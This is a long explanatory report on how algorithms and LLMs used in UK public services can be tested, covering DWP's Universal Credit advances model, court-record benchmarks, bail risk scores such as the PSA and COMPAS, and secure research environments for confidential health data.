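Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment. A DWP model scores these requests and refers the riskiest to staff, who decide whether to pay.

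DWP's own analysis of the model, from February 2024, found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It became public through a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. A committee of MPs later found that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". DWP promised in response to publish its analyses of bias, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

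The result was DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model refers each group and how often those referrals are correct, meaning that staff then refuse to pay. A figure of 2 means twice as likely as the comparison group:

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
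| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figures for people aged 55–65 are the most worrying, because the model refers them far more often and is correct about them far less often. People aged 66 or over were 49 times as likely to be referred as those aged 35–44, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

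DWP points out that referrals of non-UK nationals are correct about as often as referrals of UK nationals, so staff have equally good reason to check them. But because the model refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, the share of them it wrongly refers is also about 2.3 times as large. Amsterdam chose to measure this share, and a smaller gap led the city to retrain Smart Check.

DWP considers a result good when the two figures move in the same direction, as they do for couples, but this is a weak test. Referrals of couples are correct only a quarter as often as those of single people. If more than about 21% of referrals of single people are correct, the model wrongly refers a larger share of couples than of single people, even though it refers a smaller share of couples overall. The assessment doesn't report what percentage of referrals of single people are correct, so it doesn't show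 whether this happens.

Staff do not see the model's score, and its referrals reach them mixed with random low-risk requests, which makes it harder for them to assume that every case is suspicious. DWP calculates that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as efficiently as random checks, but this calculation assumes that the model was right whenever staff refused a request, and staff can be wrong.

The analysis also covers only one characteristic protected by equality law, age. Claimants can skip the questions about ethnicity and similar matters, and fewer than 70% of those the model referred had answered them. DWP therefore can't tell whether the model treats people of different races or religions differently. It could try surveying a sample of referred claimants, or linking their records to other official data where the law allows.

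DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination, kept the model in use, and promised to retrain it and repeat the analysis. It also noted that when the model referred a request and staff then approved it, the person typically waited only one extra day. That is much less intrusive than an investigation in Amsterdam, but a day can matter to someone with no money for food. The direct benefit has also been small. In a letter to MPs in December 2025, DWP put it at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests.

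Outsiders have had less access in the UK than in the Netherlands. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, looked into claims that the model discriminates by nationality. After DWP showed them classified material, IMA staff were assured that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) announced that it would take no further action. But Smart Check didn't use nationality either, and its first version still wrongly flagged far more people with non-Western nationalities. Other facts about a person can stand in for nationality, so a tester has to look at the results as well as the inputs.

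In October 2026, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister gave none of these figures but replied that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The advances model refers requests to staff for review, so the reply may be accurate but still leave out the people Spencer was asking about.

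Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that internal analyses it obtained reveal disparities in several pilot models as well. DWP is now testing another model, which picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, and says that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). If DWP published the same totals for each group that Amsterdam gave the journalists, anyone could work out how many people the new model wrongly selects, without DWP releasing any claimant's record.

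## What can court records test?

Unlike DWP, courts publish many of their decisions in full, with reasons. But a published judgment is only one of three kinds of court record, and each supports different tests:

| Record | Contains | Leaves out | Access for UK testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published judgment | The judge's account of the facts, the decision and the reasons | Settled cases, most oral argument, evidence the judge didn't mention, sealed material | Free to read, but bulk analysis needs a licence |
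| Case-management data | Dates, types of case, hearings and outcomes | Evidence, arguments and reasons | Accredited researchers only |
| Full case file | The claim, the response, witness statements and other evidence | Much of what people said at the hearing, the terms of most settlements, sealed material | Rare |

Only the full case file comes close to the information a judge has before deciding. Many disputes also settle before a hearing, so a test built from judgments covers only those that the two sides couldn't resolve themselves.

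### What UK testers can get

The National Archives publishes judgments on its website, Find Case Law. Its *Open Justice Licence v1.0* lets anyone read, share and quote them for free, even commercially. "Computational analysis" needs a separate licence. According to The National Archives' *When you need permission*, this includes any automated bulk search that extracts or enriches what the records contain, so building a benchmark from thousands of judgments would almost certainly count. Applying is free, and applicants have to supply a short public statement of their reasons.

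Public bodies need the licence too. The National Archives' *Public sector re-use* explains that the Archives holds the data only to publish it, so a department that wants a data sharing agreement must ask HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which runs the courts. HMCTS (2026) separately licenses analysis of the hearing lists it publishes, but those lists don't show how the hearings ended.

Find Case Law is also not a random sample of court decisions. *Mission Possible! Free Access to Case Law and The National Archives* (Hoadley, Conroy and Nemsic, 2023), written by three staff of a law firm, argued a year after Find Case Law launched that it might not provide the full body of case law.

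The main source of case-management data is the Ministry of Justice's *Data First*, a programme that links records from courts, prisons and probation in England and Wales. Researchers can use it to follow a criminal case from the magistrates' court to the Crown Court. Universities, public bodies, companies and charities can all apply, according to HMCTS's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service Data Access Panel*. The research must be in the public interest, and researchers see only de-identified records inside secure systems. The dataset that joins the civil, family and criminal courts is still fairly new to researchers. ADR UK's *First research users of the Data First* announced the dataset's first two users in December 2024.

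Data like these can test a tool that predicts something the courts record, such as another prosecution. They can't show whether an LLM summarises evidence well, because they contain no evidence to summarise.

### Predicting employment tribunal rulings

Researchers who can't get case files often test AI on published judgments instead. The largest recent British example, *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026), used 13,253 employment tribunal judgments covering 33,158 claims. For each claim, a model received a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 words. It had to predict whether the worker would win, lose or get some other result.

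An LLM wrote both the descriptions and the summaries from the judgments. The team suspected that these texts gave away the outcome through wording such as a judge's remark that a claimant "failed to establish" something. At least one of two expert annotators found such clues in 289 of the 1,128 test claims (25.6%), and all but one of the trained models did better on these claims than on the rest.

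To measure the effect, the team had the LLM DeepSeek pick out 200 giveaway phrases from the 5,000 three-word phrases that their best model used. They then trained one version of the model on only those phrases and another without them. The scores below are averages of precision and recall across the three outcomes, so rare outcomes count as much as common ones. A model that always answered "lose" would score about 0.2.

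| Who or what made the predictions | Score |
|---|---|
| Best model | 0.623 |
| Same model, trained without the 200 phrases | 0.616 |
| Model trained on only the 200 phrases | 0.561 |
| DeepSeek, shown five examples | 0.54 |
| Employment law specialists | about 0.51 |
| DeepSeek, shown none | 0.47 |

A model given only the suspicious phrases outperformed the specialists, but removing those phrases hardly lowered the score. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use these giveaways when they are available but can also use other information.

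The second conclusion is less certain than the first. DeepSeek agreed with a law professor on only 53% of the 30 phrases checked, so its list is unreliable and many giveaways may have stayed in the text. Some phrases on the list also look harmless. For example, "unauthorised deduction from" is part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages, and a worker could write it on the form before any judge saw the case. Removing phrases also doesn't restore the facts that the judge left out because they didn't support the decision.

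The paper cites earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights in which models did worse when they had to use documents written before the judgment. Those lower scores might be a fairer guide to real performance, although the documents may also have lacked facts that the court learned later.

The comparison with specialists also needs care, because they had to judge a claim from about 80 words, which no lawyer would do for a client, while the models had learned from 32,030 earlier outcomes. In its guidelines for annotators, *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), the benchmark this study builds on, treats expert predictions as an "upper bound" on performance. When a simple model beats that bound, a tester should look for data leaks before crediting it with legal skill. The outcome labels also count a settled claim as a loss, even though the employer may have paid.

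### What would detained defendants have done?

Bail records cannot show whether detained defendants would have come back to court if released, and no licence can supply that information. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and detain the other 300. A new tool would release 800, made up of 680 of the 700, of whom 95 missed court, and 120 of the 300 whom the judges detained. Nobody knows how many of those 120 would have missed court.

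Suppose a tool would release 800 defendants, of whom judges released 680 and detained 120, and 95 of the 680 missed court. If all 120 detained defendants would have appeared in court, the tool's failure rate is 95 ÷ 800 = 11.9%. If none would have, it is (95 + 120) ÷ 800 = 26.9%. The records alone cannot narrow that range. If 3 of the other 20 people the judges released also missed court, the judges' own failure rate is 98 ÷ 700 = 14%, so the tool's rate could be lower than theirs or almost twice as high. This problem, called selective labels, also affects appeals and fraud investigations.

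The judges may have detained the 120 for reasons that nobody entered in the database, such as a threat to leave the state, so researchers can't simply assume that the 120 would have behaved like the 680 and that the tool's failure rate would also be 14%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out when researchers can get a single answer from such data. Roughly, among defendants who look the same on paper, the judge's choice must be unrelated to how they would behave if released, and every kind of defendant must have some chance of release. If judges act on information that isn't in the records, researchers may have to settle for a range.

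### Strict and lenient judges in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) offers a partial solution to the problem. It uses the near-random assignment of defendants to judges in New York, where some judges release more people than others.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers can take the 90 whom the lenient judge released and have an algorithm choose the 10 riskiest to detain. Because the lenient judge released the remaining 80, the researchers know what those defendants did and can compare them with the 80 whom the strict judge released. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes this method, called contraction, as a heuristic that showed algorithms could outperform some judges.

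The comparison is fair only if the two judges get similar defendants. It also can't test a tool that would release more people than the most lenient judges do. The algorithm benefits from some human judgment, because the lenient judge has already detained the 10 people who seemed most dangerous in person.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from a simulation that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by 42.0% with no more crime. Judges may care about more than the overall crime rate, so the team also checked other results and found that violent crime and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail both fell in the simulation. These gains assume that judges would follow the algorithm.

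The economist Ashesh Rambachan later analyzed 758,027 New York decisions and found that at least 32% of judges made decisions that didn't fit any consistent and accurate weighing of the risks. Algorithms would be 20% more accurate than judges at predicting who returns to court, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Rambachan stressed that replacing judges with algorithms would not necessarily be better, because that depends on what the justice system is trying to achieve.

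### A randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) on live cases. The PSA uses age and nine facts about criminal history to rate how likely someone is to miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the recommendation was available at a randomly chosen half of first hearings. The court official who acts as judge at these hearings could ignore it, and chose between cash bail, which a defendant must pay to get out, and release on a signature.

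The random split avoids part of the selective labels problem. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, the judge frees 600 people who go on to commit no new crime. With the score, the judge frees 620 such people. Because the split is random, both halves contain about the same number of people who would commit no new crime if freed. Nobody knows that number, but the judge must have imposed needless cash bail on about 20 fewer people in the half with the score. The method shows the difference the score made, but not how often the judge was wrong in either half.

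*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 1,891 of the cases, about 40% of the total. It had to assume that the score affected defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if the judge told a defendant about a bad score. It also assumed that seeing a score in one case didn't change how the judge handled the next, and used only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible.

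The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but made no fewer mistakes. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported similar results for the whole trial. Defendants with the second-highest score for new crime were less likely to be released on a signature when the recommendation was available (45% against 58%). Across the trial, 28% of defendants committed a new crime when the score was available and 27% when it wasn't, a difference probably due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't clearly change either.

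Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the score was a poor guide to risk, since people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Second, they estimate that the bail decision changes the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. If so, even a perfect prediction would have done little to reduce crime. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men.

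### Would the judge beat an algorithm alone?

No algorithm made decisions by itself in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how well one would have done. The score's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions. In the half of cases where the judge did not see the score, it recommended cash bail for 36.5% of people, and the judge imposed cash bail on 25.2%. Following the score's recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail.

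The paper says that replacing the judge with the score "yields worse classification performance", but for new crime this depends on how one weighs the errors. The judge is clearly better only if a needless cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as freeing someone who then commits a crime. If the two errors count equally, the data don't show which is better. The result for violent crime is stronger. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) found that the judge was better even if needless cash bail counted only 0.35 times as much. The score was not clearly better under any weighting in either version.

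The team also asked the LLM Llama 3 to decide each case. They gave it 12 facts about the defendant and told it to weigh the risk of needless detention against the risks of release. Its decisions, too, were harsher than the judge's and would have imposed more needless cash bail in every group the team examined, by race and by sex.

This is weak evidence about LLMs in general. Llama 3 is an old model, and it was given only the facts that go into the score, while the judge also heard from lawyers. But the team has published its data, and the method needs only a model's answer in each case, so a current model could be tested on the same cases without another trial. The range would be widest for a model that recommended releasing many of the people to whom the judge gave cash bail.

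The New York and Wisconsin results are compatible because researchers in New York simulated what would happen if a strong algorithm's choices took effect, while a real judge in Wisconsin was free to ignore a weak score. The Wisconsin result is more typical of practice so far. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of the research, concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

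### The COMPAS dispute

Even if a tester knows every outcome, people may disagree about whether a score is fair. COMPAS is a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica used Florida's public records law to obtain the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, and matched them to later arrests. It found:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
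|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those not rearrested | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled lower risk, among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those labelled higher risk | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label. According to the Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), that label could lead to high bail or a longer sentence. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that the label meant about the same thing for both groups, since roughly six in ten of those who received it in each group were rearrested. If the label's meaning differed by group, a judge would have to interpret the same score differently depending on a defendant's race.

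Both sides had their figures right. As in Amsterdam, the measures conflict because the groups' underlying rates differ, and a formula shows by how much. Let *b* be the share of a group that is rearrested, *s* the share of those people whom the score labels higher risk, and *v* the share of higher-risk labels that prove correct. Then the share of people wrongly labelled, among those not rearrested, is:

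*b* ÷ (1 − *b*) × *s* × (1 − *v*) ÷ *v*

If *s* and *v* are the same for two groups but *b* differs, the result must differ too, unless the score never gives a wrong higher-risk label or never gives a correct one. Suppose that, in both groups, COMPAS had given a higher-risk label to 62% of the people who were later rearrested, and 61% of its higher-risk labels had been correct. It would still have wrongly labelled 42% of the Black defendants and 26% of the white defendants who were not rearrested, so most of the gap that ProPublica found would remain.

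A company could equalise the error rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but the same label would then indicate a different level of risk in each group. Northpointe's argument is strongest when a judge uses the score as information about risk, while ProPublica's is stronger when the label leads to detention, because some of the people detained would have done nothing wrong if released. A tester can report both measures, but somebody has to decide which matters more before the system is used.

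Northpointe's defence also depends on treating arrests as a measure of crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, then a label that predicts arrest equally well will overstate how much crime Black defendants commit. Court records can't be used to correct this because they contain only the offences that police acted on.

### Predicting a ruling doesn't test its quality

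Predicting rulings is a weaker test than predicting whether someone will miss court, because it only measures how well a model imitates judges. Scoring a system against recorded benefit decisions has the same limitation. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict judges' decisions and used it to study the judges' mistakes. They concluded that judges tend to treat irrelevant details as informative, so a model that predicted these judges perfectly would make the same mistake.

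A model can also predict the right result for reasons that no court could lawfully give. If workers without a lawyer lose more often, a model can predict that a worker will lose from the lack of a lawyer alone, without using any evidence about whether the employer broke the law. A decision can also be unlawful even if its result is right. An appeal court can set it aside because the judge ignored important evidence or gave inadequate reasons, even if a second hearing might end the same way.

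Appeal judgments would make a better test, because they usually explain what the first judge got wrong. A tester could give an LLM the original decision and ask it to identify any error of law, then have lawyers compare its answer with the appeal court's. The set should include decisions upheld on appeal, so that a model that always reports an error scores badly. The appeal rulings should also be newer than the model's training data, which might otherwise contain the answers. The test would still miss errors that nobody appealed, and the tester would need the case file to check whether a judge had ignored evidence.

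## How do secure research environments work?

Few public bodies let testers take away whole case files. Testers instead work on the records inside a trusted research environment (TRE), which the NHS calls a secure data environment (SDE). Melanie Ivarsson, who runs the Health Data Research Service (HDRS), a new government-owned company, described its approach as "more of a reading library than a lending library" in evidence for the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026).

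### The Five Safes

British TREs generally decide what to allow by using the Five Safes, a framework that ONS staff developed in the early 2000s. It divides the decision into five parts:

| Part | What the TRE requires | What this helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | A lawful purpose that benefits the public | A company searching GP records for customers |
| Safe people | Trained researchers whose employer has signed a contract | Careless handling, or misuse with no penalty |
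| Safe settings | A controlled system that records what users do | Someone copying records to a laptop |
| Safe data | Only the fields the project needs, without names or NHS numbers | A researcher recognising a neighbour |
| Safe outputs | A check on every result before it leaves | A published table that exposes a patient |

The controls support one another. A TRE can supply a project with details it needs that no hospital would publish, such as a patient's rare diagnosis and operation date, because the other controls limit who sees them and what leaves the environment.

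### From application to published result

Suppose a university team wants to test whether an LLM can spot dangerous combinations of drugs in 5,000 patients' records. The team applies by describing its purpose, its members and the records it needs. The NHS's secure data environments (SDEs) now share one application form, according to NHS England's *SDE operational readiness report, Q4 2025/26*. A committee decides whether the project is in the public interest, the researchers complete training, and their university signs a contract. Approval can take so long that a model named in the application is out of date by the time work starts, so the team would do better to ask permission to test any suitable open-weight model.

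Staff at the TRE then prepare the data by selecting the patients, replacing NHS numbers with codes and removing fields such as full postcodes. This preparation can damage a test. For example, if staff reduce exact dates to months, the team may not be able to tell which entries a doctor could see on the day of a decision. Staff often leave out doctors' notes because they can contain names, and software that removes names misses some.

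Some patients are also missing because they have opted out of sharing their data. Ivarsson told the Science and Technology Committee that 3% to 5% of people opt out, and that the share can vary with where they live and their background. A test that compares groups should therefore report how many people in each group have opted out, if the TRE can supply the figures.

Researchers work on a remote desktop with tools such as Python and SQL, which NHS England's *NHS Research Secure Data Environment Network and NHS DigiTrials* lists among the network's services. The desktop typically has no open internet connection, so researchers cannot paste a record into a public chatbot. Before they can test a model, staff have to check its files and bring them in. Companies seldom hand over the files of a closed model, so testing one takes special arrangements. Once an open-weight model is inside, the team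 runs it on the records, and clinicians with access mark its answers there.

The team then asks to take its results out of the environment. An output checker looks for anything that could identify a patient, then approves the file, asks for changes or refuses it. The team can put the figures in a paper only after approval.

### How a checker reads a table

Many checkers hide any count below a threshold, often 10. Suppose the drug test produced this table:

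| Group | Patients with a problem | Problems the LLM missed |
|---|---|---|
| White | 600 | 24 |
| Black | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 640 | 32 |

The checker would hide the 8. She would also have to hide either the 24 or the total of 32, because otherwise a reader could subtract to find the 8. If the team had already published the same table for 639 of these patients, a reader could also compare the two tables to learn about the remaining patient.

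Hiding the 8 also hides the most important result, that the LLM missed 20% of Black patients' problems and 4% of White patients'. An experienced checker might allow an exception, since the number 8 alone doesn't identify the patients. Otherwise the team needs more cases. At a 20% miss rate, the team could expect 10 misses among 50 Black patients with a problem, but at 4% it would need 250 patients. Testers should therefore ask about the threshold before they choose a sample.

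Output checking is still "a very manual process", Ivarsson told the committee, and HDRS would like to try automating it. SACRO, a project of several British universities and TREs, released software in 2023 that automates part of the checking. Researchers run their usual analysis commands through the software, which flags risky cells, can hide them, and records researchers' reasons if they request an exception. A person still makes the final decision.

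### What happened without an output check

UK Biobank is a charity that holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers. Its data come from a research study and are mostly not administrative, but it had the best-documented recent leak by approved users in Britain. In April 2026 an anonymous emailer warned the charity that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace, and staff found three listings.

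An oversight committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026) traced the listings to projects the charity had approved at Chinese hospitals. In one case, a postgraduate not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. In another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The committee believes nobody bought the data, although it had limited means of verifying what happened.

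From mid-2024, most researchers had to work on UK Biobank's online platform. Rules and technical controls restricted them from downloading records about individuals, but they could download their results, and nobody screened those files for individual records. Shared logins bypassed the checks on people, and the files left the platform unchecked. They contained no names, addresses or NHS numbers, which limited the harm.

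The Next Web reported that an investigation in March had already found UK Biobank data exposed dozens of times on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

UK Biobank barred the institutions and closed the platform. In *A message to our participants*, its chief executive, Rory Collins, announced a strict limit on the size of exported files and daily monitoring of exports. A size limit is weak protection by itself, because recording whether each of the 500,000 volunteers has a particular diagnosis takes only about 63 kilobytes, less than many charts.

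The oversight committee went further in June and decided to keep the platform closed until every output went through a check. People would probably check outputs at first, with an automated system due in early 2027. In November, the charity planned to reopen in phases, with closer vetting of researchers and institutions and more active monitoring, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

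Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, use the case to argue that oversight must continue after a project gets access. The details of the case support this, because a committee approving a researcher cannot tell in advance that she will share her password. NHS England and the government had seen part of the risk in 2025, when they agreed with UK Biobank that GP data would not be available on its platform until output checks were in place.

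### AI outputs are harder to check than tables

A table of error rates from an AI test needs the same checks as any other table, but an LLM also produces text, which may repeat parts of a patient's record. An explanation such as "this 43-year-old vet stopped lithium after her transplant" could identify the patient without naming her. A threshold for small counts doesn't work on text, so a person has to read it.

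Checking every output before it leaves the TRE is impractical when there are thousands of them. Normand and colleagues ran their system ten times on each of 277 patients, producing 2,770 outputs. At two minutes each, a checker would need about 92 hours. A team can avoid most of this work by marking the outputs inside the TRE and taking out only the scores, the types of error and a few examples with the details changed.

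Models trained on the records are a greater problem. Running a finished model does not change it, so an LLM that only reads the test files retains nothing from them once staff clear its working memory and logs. Training does change a model, and the model may memorise some of the training examples. The Colorado team trained its question drafter on 46,000 examples from real unemployment claims. If a British team did the same in a TRE, the trained model would be an output that might contain personal data.

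An outsider may be able to learn private information from a model even if it never reproduces a record. In a membership inference attack, the attacker gives the model details of a person they know and measures the model's confidence in its output. If the confidence is much higher than it is for similar people, that person's record was probably in the training data. If the model was trained only on patients with HIV, knowing that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

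In 2022 GRAIMATTER, a project by specialists in machine learning, law and TREs, recommended that researchers tell the TRE at the start if they want to take a model out, so that staff can judge the risk before months of work go into it. It also recommended that researchers attack the finished model themselves to see what it reveals about its training data. Some simple types of model, such as nearest neighbours, need particular care because they store actual training records. Nearest neighbours classifies a new patient by looking up the most similar patients in those records. SACRO's members have since built software that automates several kinds of attack.

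These tests can show that a model leaks data, but they can't prove that it is safe. An attack that does no better than guessing on average may still succeed on one patient with a very unusual history. Someone may also invent a better attack after the model has left the TRE, which by then can no longer recall every copy.

The campaign group medConfidential would avoid the problem by keeping large models inside the TRE. Its *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers can do all the abstract testing for clinical safety there and release what they learn instead of the model. This suits most evaluations, because the tester needs only the scores, but it doesn't suit a team that wants hospitals to use a model it has trained. Nicola Blackwood, who chairs HDRS, gave the Lords committee the example of PRRDetect, a cancer algorithm that researchers developed with Genomics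 England and that is already in use.

HDRS's position in June was that developers may train AI on health data only inside secure environments, and that someone must review any output before release. If the output is a model made up of several billion numbers that nobody can read, it is unclear how a reviewer should handle it.

### Three ways to work with the records

In the NHS Secure Data Environment (SDE) network, researchers work directly on pseudonymised records, in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers. NHS England runs a national SDE with coded data on hospital care, prescriptions, urgent care and deaths across England. Local NHS organisations run 11 regional SDEs, which can also hold scans, genetic data and other detailed records. Direct access to records makes this the best of the three designs for testing an LLM, because the team can open a record and see why the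 system made a mistake.

A team at the University of Oxford created OpenSAFELY in 2020 with suppliers of GP software. It lets researchers analyse GP records without seeing them. They write their analysis code using dummy data, which have the same structure as real records but describe no real people. When the code works, they send it to run on the secure systems that hold the records, and they get back only summary results that have passed a check. The platform publishes a log of the code that researchers run, so outsiders can see what they did.

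This gives patients strong protection and makes an analysis easy to repeat. It would suit a test of a fixed prescribing rule, in which a program counts how many patients the rule flags and how many are later admitted to hospital. It suits LLMs less well, because their mistakes are hard to anticipate. In the medication study, the clinician discovered that two ramipril tablets were one intended dose. A researcher who could not open the file would struggle to discover this.

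The third design links records from different parts of government. ADR UK funds and coordinates much of this work, and researchers use the data in services such as the ONS's Secure Research Service or, for Wales, the SAIL Databank at Swansea University. Suppose a team wants to know whether people who lost a disability benefit later went to hospital more often. The benefits agency and the hospitals send only names and dates of birth to a trusted organisation, which matches the records belonging to the same person and gives each person a code. The agency and hospitals then send the benefit and medical details to the TRE with only the code attached, so nobody outside the original bodies needs to hold both the names and the details.

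Linked data can supply what a single service's records lack, such as what happened to people after a decision, or characteristics the service did not record. DWP could not test its Universal Credit model for racial bias because too few claimants had answered the question about ethnicity, and linked records might fill some of the gaps. But linked datasets mostly hold codes and dates, so they are much better for testing a risk score than for testing an LLM that reads letters and claim forms.

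### Coverage, waiting times and charges

The NHS network's main figures make it look more complete than it is. It serves a population of 57 million, but in summer 2025 only about 30 million GP records were available through it, according to NHS England. NHS England's review of the 12 SDEs found that all had made progress but some were much readier than others. *Data for Research and Development Programme*, an evaluation that NHS England commissioned from the consultancy Starlight, reports that the network had supported 545 research projects by December 2025. Starlight relied on information from the programme without verifying it.

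Researchers often wait months or years for data. Ivarsson told the Lords committee that she had heard of people having "one if not two children" before their data arrived. HDRS hopes to cut the wait to weeks for common requests. Delays arise partly because each care provider in England controls its own data and may interpret the rules differently, as Starlight found. A test across several regions may need agreement from many providers.

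The regional SDEs wanted to link their records to the data that NHS England holds centrally, but none had permission at the time of the review, according to NHS England's *Recommendations*. Some planned to collect the same data again from hospitals, and the two versions might not match. An AI test could therefore give the model a file that lacks a hospital prescription the patient's doctor could see.

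The same review found 11 teams duplicating one another's work and recommended shared services. medConfidential (2025) had already asked the government to close the regional network. Closing it would remove some duplication, but the regional SDEs are where testers are most likely to find the scans and detailed local records that the national SDE lacks.

The network has agreed a common way to set charges, described in Starlight's *Appendix D*. Researchers pay the cost of delivering the project plus an amount that depends on the future value of using the data. HDRS also intends to charge enough to cover its full costs, and aims to be self-funding by about 2030. An independent test of AI for public services may have no product to sell, so someone will have to fund its access.

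### Computing power

An LLM test also needs graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. In *NHS Secure Data Environments, University Compute Infrastructure, and the UK's International Competitiveness*, Hetherington and Abubakar (2026) write that most regional SDEs lack the GPUs needed for modern AI research. Where GPUs are available, they usually come with commercial cloud services at four to ten times the price of equivalent university-owned capacity.

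The authors work at University College London, where Hetherington has directed the research computing centre, and universities would benefit if the NHS used their machines. The size of the price gap also depends on how the authors account for staff, buildings and idle time. The shortage of computing is easier to believe, because others have reported it. *The rise of new English Secure Data Environments*, a University of Bristol presentation by Rachel Denholm (2025), put computing first in a list of challenges for AI in SDEs and described such work as "early days". Researchers on the NHS medication study also could not run the largest models.

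For an evaluation, memory is often a bigger obstacle than the total amount of computing. The medication study's model, gpt-oss-120b, can run on one high-end GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters, each stored in half a byte, takes up 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven such GPUs. Processing the patient's record takes additional memory. A test on a few hundred patients might use the GPUs for only a few days, so SDEs could share a set instead of each buying its own.

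HDRS has not published a direct reply to the briefing. In June, Ivarsson told the Science and Technology Committee that she was discussing access to computing power with the government but could not yet say how much HDRS would need. According to Starlight, the existing programme had also secured £6.4 million for separate data projects on cancer research and AI training.

### Who is responsible for testing AI?

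HDRS is meant to give researchers a single place to apply for health data from across the UK. The government and Wellcome, a charitable foundation, have committed £600 million over five years, and about half of the first year's money pays to keep existing services running, including the SDEs. The then health minister, Zubir Ahmed (2026), promised in *Health Data Research Service* that it would be operational by December 2026, with new capabilities to follow. On 6 December the service announced £7.2 million for eleven research projects, alongside 43 others to improve technology across the UK, but HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) still described it as "being built".

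HDRS's role in testing AI is loosely defined. Blackwood told the Lords committee that HDRS would "enable the development and validation of AI", along with clinical safety and regulatory approval. But testing AI is not among the six goals in OECD's *UK Health Data Research Service (HDRS)* (2026), which concern data access, linkage, governance and public trust. Letting developers validate their own products is also a much smaller job than comparing rival products, as the eye screening researchers did.

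The National Data Library's remit extends beyond health. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto that the library would bring together existing research programmes and help deliver data-driven public services. In January 2025, the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan proposed using it to offer at least five valuable public datasets to AI researchers and innovators. Both documents describe the library as a source of data, and neither makes it responsible for testing the AI systems that public services buy.

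## How can a closed model be tested on confidential records?

A TRE keeps records from leaving, and the companies that build the strongest LLMs are just as careful with their models. People normally test a closed model by sending questions over the internet to its developer's servers. An NHS team can't do this with records that must stay in a TRE. The developer could send the model to the TRE instead, but if the copy were stolen, a rival could profit from it or a criminal might misuse it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that, as far as they know, no developer has given an outside evaluator an unencrypted copy of a leading model so that a test could stay secret.

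*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing works only if both sides can protect their secrets, and that existing methods do especially little to protect the evaluator's.

### Why test questions must stay secret

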